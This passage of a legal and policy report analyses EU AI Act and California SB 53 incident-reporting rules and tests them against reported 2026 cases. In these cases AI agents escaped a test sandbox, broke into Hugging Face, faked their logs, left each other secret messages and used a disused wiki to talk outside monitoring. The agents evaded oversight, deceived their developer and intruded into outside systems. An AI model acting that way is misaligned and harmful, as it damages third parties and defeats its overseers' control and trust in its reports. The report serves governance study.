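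The definition does not list the laws that qualify, but equality law is the most obvious candidate. EU directives prohibit discrimination at work on grounds of sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. Outside work, they mostly cover only race and sex.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) fills some of the gaps. It requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and process it fairly, restricts the use of sensitive data such as health and religion, and limits fully automated decisions. If a school-admissions tool inferred pupils' religion and lowered some of their scores because of it, the equality directives might not apply, but the GDPR very probably would.

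Consumer law is a less certain case. The Charter has an article on consumer protection, but many consumer rules protect people's money. Few lawyers would call a misleading advertisement for a phone contract a breach of fundamental rights law. The EU's 2023 consumer credit directive is a stronger case, because it prohibits discrimination in lending on any of the grounds in the Charter's non-discrimination article. These include age, which the general equality directives do not cover in lending.

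The AI Act might be one of these laws, since its declared aims include protecting fundamental rights. If it is, some breaches of its technical rules could count as serious incidents, provided that an incident or malfunction led to them. The rights limb leaves out rights that only national law protects. If a country prohibits discrimination on a ground that no EU law mentions, a tool could discriminate on that ground thousands of times without necessarily causing a serious incident.

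Applying this part of the definition requires a legal judgement. A rule that marks down career breaks does not mention sex, but it puts women at a disadvantage. EU law treats this as indirect discrimination unless the rule pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The hypothetical hiring tool is an easy case, since the penalty appeared after an update and no employer seems to have wanted it. If employers had asked for it, lawyers could argue for years about whether their reasons were good enough, but the provider would have at most 15 days to report. The duty not to discriminate also falls mainly on the employer, so a provider that reports a breach may be telling the authorities that its own customers have broken the law.

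### How large a violation of rights must be

The fundamental-rights part of the definition does not contain the word "serious". Read literally, it would cover the unlawful refusal of one loan to one person. The Commission rejects this reading because Article 73 concerns only serious incidents, and because authorities would otherwise receive reports that require no action from them. It considers only infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale" to be reportable, but gives no figure for "large scale". Besides the biometric system, its examples are a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender, and a credit-scoring system that excludes people whose names come from a certain region or who live in certain neighbourhoods.

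The practical argument for a filter is strong, since a large bank refuses many loans every day and some of those refusals are bound to be unlawful. The Commission's reading of the text is less convincing. The legislators wrote "serious" into three outcomes and left it out of the fourth, and courts often assume that such differences are deliberate. The OECD's definition of a serious AI incident, which the Commission reprints in a footnote, does require a serious violation of rights, so the legislators could easily have used similar wording in the AI Act. The Commission bases its narrow reading on the words "intended to protect fundamental rights", but these describe the purpose of a law, not how many people a violation affects.

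On the Commission's reading, a rights violation must be both severe and large in scale to be reportable. This matters most when one person suffers a great deal. If a biometric system wrongly matches a man to a crime scene and the police hold him for a month, the violation of his rights is grave but not large in scale. The provider would not have to report it unless the detention also seriously harmed his health or the error was part of a wider pattern. If either severity or scale were enough, the provider would have to report this man's case, but providers would not have to report every refused loan.

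### Widespread infringement

The Act uses another term, "widespread infringement", to set a shorter deadline for harm that crosses borders. It means an act or omission that breaks EU law protecting individuals and harms, or is likely to harm, an interest they share. It can qualify in two ways:

- It affects people in at least two member states other than the one where it took place, where the provider is based or, if the deployer committed it, where the deployer is based.
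- The same operator commits the same kind of infringement in at least three member states at the same time.

The Act does not put "and" or "or" between these conditions, but EU consumer-protection law uses an almost identical pair as alternatives.

Suppose an Irish company releases a faulty update to its hiring tool, and the tool then unlawfully rejects women in France and Spain. The Commission interprets "act or omission" broadly enough to include releasing the update, so this is probably a widespread infringement, which the company would have two days to report. If the company sold the tool only to Irish employers, it would have 15 days, even if the tool rejected just as many women.

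The Commission applies the two-day limit to a widespread infringement only when it is also a serious incident, so on its reading the words "likely to harm" do not require reports before anyone has suffered. Article 73, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, supports this reading because the two-day rule sets a deadline for a report that the article already limits to serious incidents. The draft lists environmental protection, public health and the functioning of democratic institutions as examples of shared interests. It does not mention equal treatment, although nothing in the definition excludes it.

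### From the deployer to the rights bodies

The organisation that uses a high-risk system will often notice a problem before the company that built it does. Article 26(5) of the Act therefore requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authorities. The Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's obligations. That could be a heavy burden for a small employer, which would have to investigate software it did not write.

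The provider reports to the authority in each member state where the incident occurred, or in the deployer's home state if the provider doesn't know the exact location. A provider whose tool discriminated in nine countries might therefore have to file nine reports. The provider may send an incomplete report first to meet the deadline and complete it later. Each national authority must also tell the Commission immediately about every serious incident, whether or not the authority has acted on it.

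Market surveillance authorities pass rights reports on to other public bodies, such as equality bodies, which can also request documents. Under the Digital Omnibus on AI, the 2026 regulation that postponed the high-risk rules, these bodies send their requests to the market surveillance authority, which must obtain the documents from the provider or deployer where necessary. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) add that rights bodies keep any powers they have under other laws to question companies directly.

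Article 73 does not require anyone to tell the victims, so the women whom the hiring tool rejected might never learn that an authority had a report about it. Fernández Ashman and colleagues also criticise the draft for giving users, researchers, civil society groups and whistleblowers no structured way to report incidents. The Act lets people complain to an authority about a suspected breach, but a rejected applicant might not suspect one.

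The Digital Omnibus also changed who receives some of these reports. The amended articles (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) put the AI Office in charge of AI systems built on a general-purpose model if the same company or corporate group makes both, and of AI systems within very large online platforms and search engines. Providers of high-risk systems in either category report serious incidents to the AI Office instead of a national authority. For example, if an AI company built a hiring tool on its own model, it would report discrimination by the tool to the same office that supervises the model. The rule on systems built on a company's own model has exceptions, including systems for critical infrastructure and the courts, and AI in regulated products.

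### Sectors that owe only rights reports

Many industries already report accidents to their own regulators. To avoid duplication, Article 73 requires two groups of providers to report only breaches of fundamental rights protections. The first group provides systems for listed high-risk uses, such as credit scoring, and already has equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws. The second provides AI that is a medical device or a safety component of one. Both groups report a death caused by their system to the sector's regulator under the sector's own rules, but they must report discrimination under the AI Act.

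The Commission applies this exception to most high-risk uses in finance and critical infrastructure. In one of its examples, a system that decides where to cut power during shortages uses a stand-in for household income and repeatedly cuts off poorer areas. In another, a lender's model uses postcodes and rejects applicants from mainly minority neighbourhoods.

As a result, some of the Commission's examples would not lead to a report under Article 73. For instance, the draft explains indirect causation using software that misreads a medical scan and leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. Such software would usually count as a medical device, so medical-device law would cover the harm to the patient.

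The infrastructure exception is more doubtful. In the Act, it depends on whether the provider has an equivalent reporting duty, but the Commission's draft applies it to all high-risk systems in critical infrastructure. The EU's infrastructure laws place their duties mainly on operators such as power and water companies, and a software firm that supplies them may have none. If such a firm relied on the draft and its system caused a fatal failure, the only report might come from the operator, which may not know the software was at fault.

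Article 73 does not apply to AI in cars, aircraft and ships. The Digital Omnibus added machinery to this group, but the Commission must add rules to the machinery regulation that reflect Article 73 and apply by 2 August 2028. Makers of toys and lifts remain under Article 73 and may have to report the same incident twice, although the Commission has proposed a single entry point for reports under several other EU laws.

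### What the Digital Omnibus left in force

The Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules were due to apply. According to its recitals, the rules were delayed because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. The amended Article 113, which sets the Act's starting dates, postpones only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so its August 2026 start date did not change.

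Besides the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, the postponed sections include Article 26, so deployers do not yet have to tell providers about serious incidents. They also include the duty of certain deployers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that this duty starts on 2 December 2027 and that the Commission is consulting on a template for the assessment until January.

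Article 73 probably binds almost nobody at present. The classification rules are missing, and Article 111 also exempts every high-risk system now on sale because it reached the market before the new dates. A regulator could reply that the legislators postponed three named sections but not Article 73, presumably on purpose. Even so, a company penalised in 2027 for failing to report a biased hiring tool would have a good defence. The discrimination would still be illegal, but the company would probably not have to report it as an AI incident.

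The exemption will also cover some units sold after the December 2027 deadline. According to the recitals, once a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the deadline, it can keep selling the same type and model afterwards, as long as the design remains unchanged. This gives companies a reason to release products before the deadline and then leave the design alone, even if changing it would reduce discrimination.

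The penalties for failing to report are uneven. Article 99 of the Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of listed provisions. These include the deployer's duties in Article 26 but not Article 73, so the penalty for a provider that fails to report to a national authority depends largely on national law. The Digital Omnibus closed this gap for systems under the AI Office, which can impose fines at that level for a breach of any applicable provision. The Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that refuses to cooperate with an investigation.

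### Reports on the most capable models

Article 55 places separate duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. They must track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Their reports must include possible corrective measures, which the reporting forms in California, New York and Illinois do not cover.

The two European duties both use the term "serious incident", but it fits models less well. Article 3(49) refers to an incident or malfunctioning of an AI *system*, and a general-purpose model is a component that companies use to build systems. The Commission acknowledges in its draft that the Act defines a serious incident only for systems. For models, it refers companies to separate guidelines and to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Companies that sign the Code agree to report serious incidents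 under Commitment 9 of its Safety and Security chapter, and the Commission accepts this as a way to show compliance with Article 55. Signing is voluntary, and the recitals of the Digital Omnibus describe such codes as having limited legal effect. A company that does not sign must still comply with Article 55 and find its own way to show that it does.

The Commission has also issued a reporting template for these models, with deadlines that the Act does not contain. The law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists these deadlines, which closely follow those in Article 73.

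| | High-risk systems (Article 73) | General-purpose models with systemic risk (Commission template) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | Not a listed outcome | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment; infringement of rights law | 15 days | 15 days |
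| Later reports | A complete report if the first was incomplete | Every four weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident |
| Usual recipient | National market surveillance authority | AI Office |

The five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches is the biggest difference, because Article 3(49) does not list such a breach among its outcomes. If thieves copied a model's weights in March and used them to injure someone in November, California would not require a report until the injury. The European template would give the company five days to report the theft itself. A company could object that a reporting form cannot add an outcome to the Act's definition, and no court has yet ruled on this.

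The hypothetical model that switched off its own logs fits the European definition poorly, because it injured nobody, damaged no property, broke no obvious rights law and released no data. It would be reportable only if the episode counted as a serious cybersecurity breach and the Act covered a model used only by the developer's own staff. The Act exempts some research before release, but Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that models never released publicly may still fall under it.

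The template keeps the part of the definition that covers rights. If a frontier model unlawfully exposed thousands of people's medical records, its developer would probably have to report it to the AI Office within 15 days. The state laws would require a report only if the exposure also fit one of their four categories.

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply. Under Article 101 it can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €300 million, compared with $1 million for a first failure to report in New York. The Chinese technology site Huxiu reports in *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) that the Commission confirmed on 29 August that it had taken its first enforcement step, sending information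 requests about systemic risk to more than 30 providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Companies and regulators are still working out which events require a report. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face was reportable but that future incidents may not be. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson said in September that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another security incident, known as "RubyGems". The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. Uuk writes that by late November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU, and what the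 companies had changed in response.

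## AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026, tested against the definitions

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed break-ins in which an AI agent entered an outside organisation's computer system without being told to. The best known happened at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. California's emergency office decided that the state's law did not require a report. OpenAI reported the event to the European Union's AI Office anyway, and lawyers still disagree about whether it had to.

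### What happened at Hugging Face

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had carried out a serious breach of its systems from start to finish. Five days later, OpenAI said that the agents were its own. According to Arnold and Llerena, the company had been testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, could carry out cyberattacks. For the test, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and put the models in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet access. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test, apparently without human instruction.

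The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board that agents were using inside OpenAI's systems, and that about 700 joined the attack. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), the intruder collected passwords and access keys and spread through several of Hugging Face's internal systems over a weekend. Nobody was hurt. An automatically generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), says that no customer data was stolen, and Arnold and Llerena describe the financial harm as limited.

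It is less clear when OpenAI could have known. The company says it learned of the break-in only after Hugging Face disclosed it. But it has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, and Huxiu reports that OpenAI staff noticed abnormal communication between models that month and let training continue. METR and Redwood Research, two AI research groups, published an outside investigation in late August. OpenAI limited it to 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Reporting deadlines run from when a company learns of an incident, so the investigation left out much of what a regulator would need to decide whether a report was late.

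### The three categories that require harm

Only California's law was in force in July. The New York and Illinois laws start to apply in January 2027, but they use the same four categories, so the analysis would be the same for a similar break-in next year.

The first category, which covers stolen, altered or wrongly accessed model weights, doesn't fit because the agents were after test answers. Hugging Face stores the weights of many models, so a similar break-in could easily expose some. Even then, the incident would qualify only if the weights belonged to a frontier model and someone was injured as a result.

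The second category covers a catastrophic risk that comes true. The agents engaged in two of the listed kinds of conduct when they carried out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. The event falls outside the category only because it killed nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage.

Loss of control, the third category, describes the event best. The European Commission's digital spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said in September that the EU had "seen many losses of control recently", according to The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026). California's law also requires death or bodily injury, so the category does not apply. The July 2025 draft of the law would also have counted damage to money or property rights. The break-in would probably have been reportable under that draft, because Hugging Face had to spend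 money on cleaning up.

### The deception category

The fourth category requires no injury, but an event must meet all of its conditions. In July, when little information was public, Arnold and Llerena doubted that the break-in met them. On some points, evidence published since then strengthens the case for reporting it.

One requirement is that the model used deceptive techniques. In July, nobody outside the company could tell whether the agents had tried to hide anything, and Arnold and Llerena thought they might just have used every available means to finish the task. According to Mission Local, the August investigation found that agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log is deceptive on almost any definition. However, *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, by Küsters, summarises an early August talk in which two OpenAI employees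 did not treat concealment as the main problem. In some records, the agents seem to have recognised that their actions were illegitimate.

The deception must also target the developer and be used to subvert its controls or monitoring. Breaking into Hugging Face does not meet this condition, because Hugging Face is an outside company. The escape does not meet it either if the agents got out through a software flaw without misleading anyone. The faked logs fit much better, because OpenAI would have relied on them. Submitting stolen answers as test results might also count as deceiving OpenAI, but it is less clear that this subverts a control.

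The exception for evaluations in California's law probably does not help OpenAI, because it applies only to an evaluation designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour. OpenAI was testing whether its models could attack targets in a closed environment, and there is no sign that it was testing whether they would fake their logs. Mission Local describes the law as covering incidents that happen "outside of an evaluation", which makes the exception sound broader than it is.

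The remaining condition, that the episode demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk", is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena accept that a model that is better at cyberattacks can do more damage, but they point out that most improvements in AI have the same effect. In their view, a break-in with no injuries and little financial loss is far less severe than an event that kills more than 50 people.

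The law's test is whether the episode demonstrated a greater risk, even if it did not nearly cause a disaster. A developer could have doubted before July, but not afterwards, that hundreds of agents would coordinate an attack on a real company against the developer's wishes. An unsupervised cyberattack is also one of the routes to catastrophe that the law lists. A developer could reply that it already knew its models were capable of this, so the public learned something new from the event but the company saw no increase in risk. The law doesn't specify a baseline, so either argument could succeed. On the facts known by September, OpenAI could have filed a report in good faith, but it could also have obtained reputable legal advice not to file.

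### California's ruling

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing of the state's privacy and consumer protection committee on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that this was because SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

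The reason holds for ordinary crimes against AI companies. If criminals steal a company's payroll records, the state's emergency planners have no special interest in the theft. At Hugging Face, however, an AI company's own models carried out the attack after escaping from where the company meant to keep them. The statement does not explain why that fails the deception test, and the hearing took place more than two weeks before investigators published the evidence about the faked logs. The office may have carefully considered the category and rejected it, but it has not said so publicly.

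The emergency office's ruling does not settle the matter. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, and Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the break-in. A court could also read the definition differently. But other developers now know how the agency that receives the reports interprets the law, and a company that does not want to report a similar event can cite the ruling.

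The committee's chair, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in. A spokesperson for Governor Newsom replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The act's yearly review does not cover the definition of an incident, so the legislature would have to update it.

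### Whether a break-in fits the European definition

European law requires less harm than California's. But a cyberattack is not itself one of the four outcomes in Article 3(49) of the AI Act, so an attack counts only if it leads to one of them. Nobody died or suffered serious harm to their health in the attack on Hugging Face, which rules out one outcome and leaves the other three.

The first of these is disruption of critical infrastructure, which must be irreversible. The attack on Hugging Face would not qualify because Hugging Face contained it, even though the platform matters to many software developers and a lawyer could argue that some essential services depend on it.

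Serious harm to property is more plausible. If Hugging Face had to take compromised servers out of service and rebuild them, the damage might meet the test in the Commission's draft, which looks for unusable property and a loss above 5% of the purchase price. But the draft doesn't explain how to apply that test to stolen data or to a server that works again a few days later. The draft is also weak authority here because it would not bind a court and the Commission wrote it for high-risk systems.

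The third possibility is a breach of the law protecting fundamental rights, and it depends on whether the agents reached personal data.

OpenAI also has a reason to report that does not depend on the four outcomes. It signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets the same five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches as the Commission's reporting template, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. If OpenAI learned of the break-in on 16 July, the deadline was 21 July, the day it made the incident public. But the Code is voluntary, and a company that had refused to sign could argue that a cyberattack with no other consequences was not a serious incident.

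### The exemption for research and testing

The larger dispute is about whether the Act applied at all. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model on the market. Küsters, of the German think tank cep, argues that this exemption probably puts the break-in outside the reporting rules, because the model was unreleased and the test was internal. Huxiu points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. On that reading, the reporting duty did not yet cover OpenAI's unreleased model.

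Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, takes the same view. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which retells a Euronews report, quotes him as saying that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He adds that the legislators never imagined agents escaping during tests, and that it would be a stretch to say an escaped agent had been put into service.

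A Commission official told Euronews anonymously that the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and then affects the EU market. The Commission compares the event to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the break-in affected customers in the EU.

The comparison is a good argument for having such a rule, but a weaker one for thinking the Act already contains it. The duties begin when a company places a model on the market, which normally means supplying it to customers. If a model escapes and damages someone's servers, it has affected the market, but no one has supplied it. A court might accept the Commission's reading if it cared mainly about the Act's purpose, but probably not if it kept to the definitions.

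The first of the Commission's two better arguments is that GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack. Digital SME, an association of smaller European technology companies, points out that Sol had been released and was available in Europe, and that its provider had a duty to report serious incidents. If Sol was already on sale when the test took place, the exemption for work before a release would not obviously cover it. OpenAI would presumably answer that the unreleased model was chiefly responsible, as the company has said. But the Act covers incidents to which a system contributed indirectly, so a supporting role by Sol might be enough to require a report.

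The other argument comes from Article 2(8) itself, whose exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI meant to test its models in a closed environment, but part of the test took place on another company's servers. However, the Act uses "testing in real-world conditions" for planned trials of a product outside the laboratory, such as a hospital trying out new software, and an accident does not easily fit that meaning.

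Bastians and Herbosch conclude that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. One reason is that this break-in involved Sol, a released model. If only an unreleased model had attacked Hugging Face, the Commission would have had to rely on the laboratory comparison and a strained reading of "real-world conditions".

Therefore, neither California's law nor the AI Act clearly covers this event. California's law applies to frontier models before release, including those a developer uses only internally, but it mostly requires an injury. The AI Act does not require an injury, but it may not apply to an unreleased model.

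### What the AI Office did with the report

OpenAI told the AI Office about the break-in, and Anthropic provided documents about its own cases. The AI Office judged these voluntary disclosures insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, which also relies on Euronews. The AI Office sent its first formal requests to any provider on 24 August, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

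Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in October that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. According to Uuk, by late November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more information, including about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

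None of this is a finding that either company broke the law. It does show that the AI Office can ask questions without first establishing that an event was a serious incident, so the definition matters less once the Commission knows about it. The definition still matters a great deal for undisclosed events. Bot Mutiny reports that the Commission's panel of independent scientific advisers warned Virkkunen in October that many incidents may go unreported.

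At a press briefing on 11 September, Regnier said the Commission could also restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. Recalling an unreleased model would make little sense, since no customer has it.

### The German wiki

Another OpenAI case was in some ways a harder test because it caused almost no harm. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI agents took over a disused German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, writing about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered the activity, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. Reuters reported that the company's leaders had known for weeks. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, OpenAI had treated the wiki case as misalignment, meaning that a model had behaved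 in ways its developer did not intend, while it had handled the Hugging Face case as a security incident.

Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover the wiki. No one was injured, and messages on an abandoned website are weak evidence of a greater risk of catastrophe, even if they helped agents avoid OpenAI's monitoring.

*OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) finds that none of the European outcomes clearly applies. Nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, no published account suggests a breach of rights law, and filling a disused wiki with agents' messages falls far short of serious harm to property. That seems right, although the Commission's 5% test gives a strange result here. The wiki is worth almost nothing, so an afternoon spent deleting posts could cost more than 5% of its value. Euronews (2026) gives misalignment incidents as an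 example of what companies must report to the AI Office, but Article 3(49) does not mention misalignment.

OpenAI seems to have filed a report anyway. On 7 September, Regnier told reporters that the Commission had "indeed received an incident report", according to AFP. AFP, Reuters and Euronews all took this to mean the wiki incident, and they are probably right, since Regnier was answering questions about it. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the wiki. Regnier did not name the incident in the remark AFP quoted, so Euractiv may have thought it referred to Hugging Face. The Commission has not said when the report arrived or which provision OpenAI filed it under.

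Hennis suggests two reasons a company might report an incident it did not have to. Under the Code of Practice, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which makes reporting less risky. OpenAI had also just promised to disclose more, so relying on a narrow reading of the law the same week would have looked bad.

### The other cases

Less is known about the remaining events, and no authority has published a ruling on them. In the table's California column, the entries for the wiki, Anthropic and Meta are based on Mission Local, while those for RubyGems and the Australian portal are based on applying the definition to the known facts.

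| Event | Known harm | Delay | California | EU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face, July | Compromised systems, stolen test answers | OpenAI went public five days after Hugging Face did | Not reportable, according to the emergency office | Reported; lawyers dispute whether it had to be |
| OpenAI: German wiki, spring | About 18,000 unwanted posts | Leaders knew for weeks before the company confirmed it | Not covered | Apparently reported; no outcome clearly fits |
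| OpenAI: RubyGems, May | Disputed | About four months, until outside researchers disclosed it | Probably not covered | No formal report by 18 September |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare statistics portal | Unauthorised access | OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government | Probably not covered | Probably outside the Act unless it affected the EU |
| Anthropic: three outside organisations | Unauthorised access | Disclosed on 31 July | Not covered | Documents volunteered; AI Office asked for more |
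| Meta: outside systems | Unauthorised access | Disclosed after OpenAI's July announcement | Not covered | The research exemption may apply |

RubyGems is a public software registry. Independent security researchers said on 11 September that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the rest. If OpenAI is right, there may have been no incident to report. Even if the agents did try to attack RubyGems, which many other companies rely on, a failed attempt would not fit any of the four European outcomes. Euractiv infers from the lack of a report that OpenAI may be interpreting its European duty fairly narrowly. That interpretation is hard to reconcile with a report about the wiki incident, which did less damage than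 a successful attack on RubyGems would have done.

Anthropic said on 31 July that its models had hacked into three outside organisations during testing (Fortune, 2026). Meta's case also happened during an evaluation, according to Huxiu. Both companies could therefore rely on the research exemption, and would have a stronger claim to it than OpenAI if only unreleased models were involved.

Outsiders were the first to disclose three of OpenAI's four cases in the table. Hugging Face announced its own breach, and independent researchers found the wiki and the activity at RubyGems. A duty to report within 72 hours or 15 days of learning about an incident does little good if the company does not notice it.

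### Which cases touched personal data

A break-in that exposed people's personal data might count as a serious incident under the part of the European definition that covers rights. HSF Kramer explains that a personal data breach is still a breach even if no human carried out the attack.

The Hugging Face incident is the strongest candidate for a personal data breach under the GDPR. According to the OECD's entry, no customer data was stolen, but unauthorised access to personal data counts as a breach even if nothing is taken. The agents also collected passwords and access keys, and a password linked to a named employee's account is usually personal data.

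The rights limb also requires that someone infringed an obligation. Hugging Face had a duty to protect the data it held, but a company can suffer a break-in without having neglected its security. OpenAI could be at fault if the law held it responsible for its agents collecting people's credentials, since it had no lawful reason to collect them. No authority has publicly taken that position yet. The Commission would also require a significant interference with rights on a large scale, and taking some employees' passwords probably would not qualify.

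The other cases are weaker. Statistics portals normally publish totals, so the Australian portal may not hold medical records, despite its name. Even if it does, EU law would rarely protect Australian patients' data in an Australian government system. OpenAI says its agents collected only public information from RubyGems. That can include developers' names and email addresses, which the GDPR protects, but collecting them is not automatically unlawful. The Anthropic and Meta cases depend on what the outside organisations kept on the systems the agents entered.

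When a break-in exposes personal data, the first report may come from the victim and go to a data protection authority rather than the AI Office. Under the GDPR, the organisation that holds the data must normally notify its data protection authority within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The GDPR does not require that authority to tell the AI Office.

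## Whether events that hurt nobody should be reported

OpenAI's agents attacked a real company in July 2026, and California required no report, largely because the attack injured nobody. Arnold and Llerena think the state laws put investigation and reporting in the wrong order. Only the deception category can apply without an injury, and it requires a report only if the developer knows that its model deceived it and that the episode demonstrated a greater risk of catastrophe. Finding out either usually takes an investigation, and the state cannot ask about an event it has not heard of.

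In July, Arnold and Llerena listed what outsiders would need to know to judge the Hugging Face break-in: how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions and incentives the agents had, and how much time and effort it took to stop them. They argue that without such answers, nobody can apply terms like "loss of control" and "deception" to a real event. The state would have to decide whether the law required a report before it had the facts it needed. Outside investigators published the evidence of faked logs about six weeks after Hugging Face announced the attack.

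The "reasonable belief" wording in New York and Illinois solves part of this problem by covering developers that are unsure what happened. It does not help a developer that knows what happened but cannot tell whether the event "materially" raised the risk, because the law gives no baseline.

The categories that require an injury are easier to apply, but they produce information late. Arnold and Llerena point out that a government would learn little from a law limited to deaths and massive damage that it would not learn anyway. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a response to a dilemma: rules made too early may lock in bad policy, but waiting may leave the public exposed, so the state gathers evidence first. If most of that evidence comes from injuries, the state gets it only after people have been hurt.

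### Triggers that do not wait for harm

The simplest alternative is a list of events that a developer must report even if nobody is hurt. Arnold and Llerena would include model theft and loss of control at the least. Theft is a good candidate because it is easy to recognise, but loss of control would first need a definition. A list can also go out of date. For example, few people drafting one in 2025 would have thought to include several hundred agents organising themselves on a message board.

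Arnold and Llerena therefore also propose a general test, under which a developer would report whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. They suggest three kinds of information:

- information that is unexpected;
- signs of advanced capability in dangerous fields such as biology and cyberattacks;
- evidence that safety or security measures failed.

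The Hugging Face break-in meets all three criteria, even for someone who finds it unimpressive. *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (Thallam, 2026) argues that the recent failures came from faulty testing environments, which years-old security standards could have prevented, and not from models outsmarting the people overseeing them. If so, the break-in is good evidence of a security failure, though only weak evidence of a new danger.

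This test is weak because a company has to guess what the government already believes, and a court would hesitate to fine it for guessing wrong. The test also covers less over time. After the first break-in by an agent surprises everyone, the tenth may change nobody's mind, but a regulator would still want to know that there had been ten. Arnold and Llerena accept that some events will become less important to report, and they want agencies to have a narrow power to revise the list by regulation. They would require a short notice for events that meet the wide trigger and keep more demanding disclosures for the narrow categories.

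*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, makes seven recommendations, two of which would expand what must be reported. One adds near misses, and the other adds incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. California's law already applies to unreleased models, so the second change would matter most in Europe, where the research exemption may cover such incidents. It would also have to specify who reports when someone other than the developer runs the test. For example, Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory, and according to Fischer and Presta, Google told the public nearly two months later, after a newspaper asked.

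The other five recommendations cover what should happen before and after a report. GovAI wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, which neither California nor the EU now requires. It also wants more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer. Tracing matters because a developer cannot report an attack that it does not know its own agents carried out. GovAI also recommends rules on which data developers must keep, and a trial of legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. Finally, developers would have to plan repairs, regulators would check that the repairs were made, and the lessons would be shared with the whole industry.

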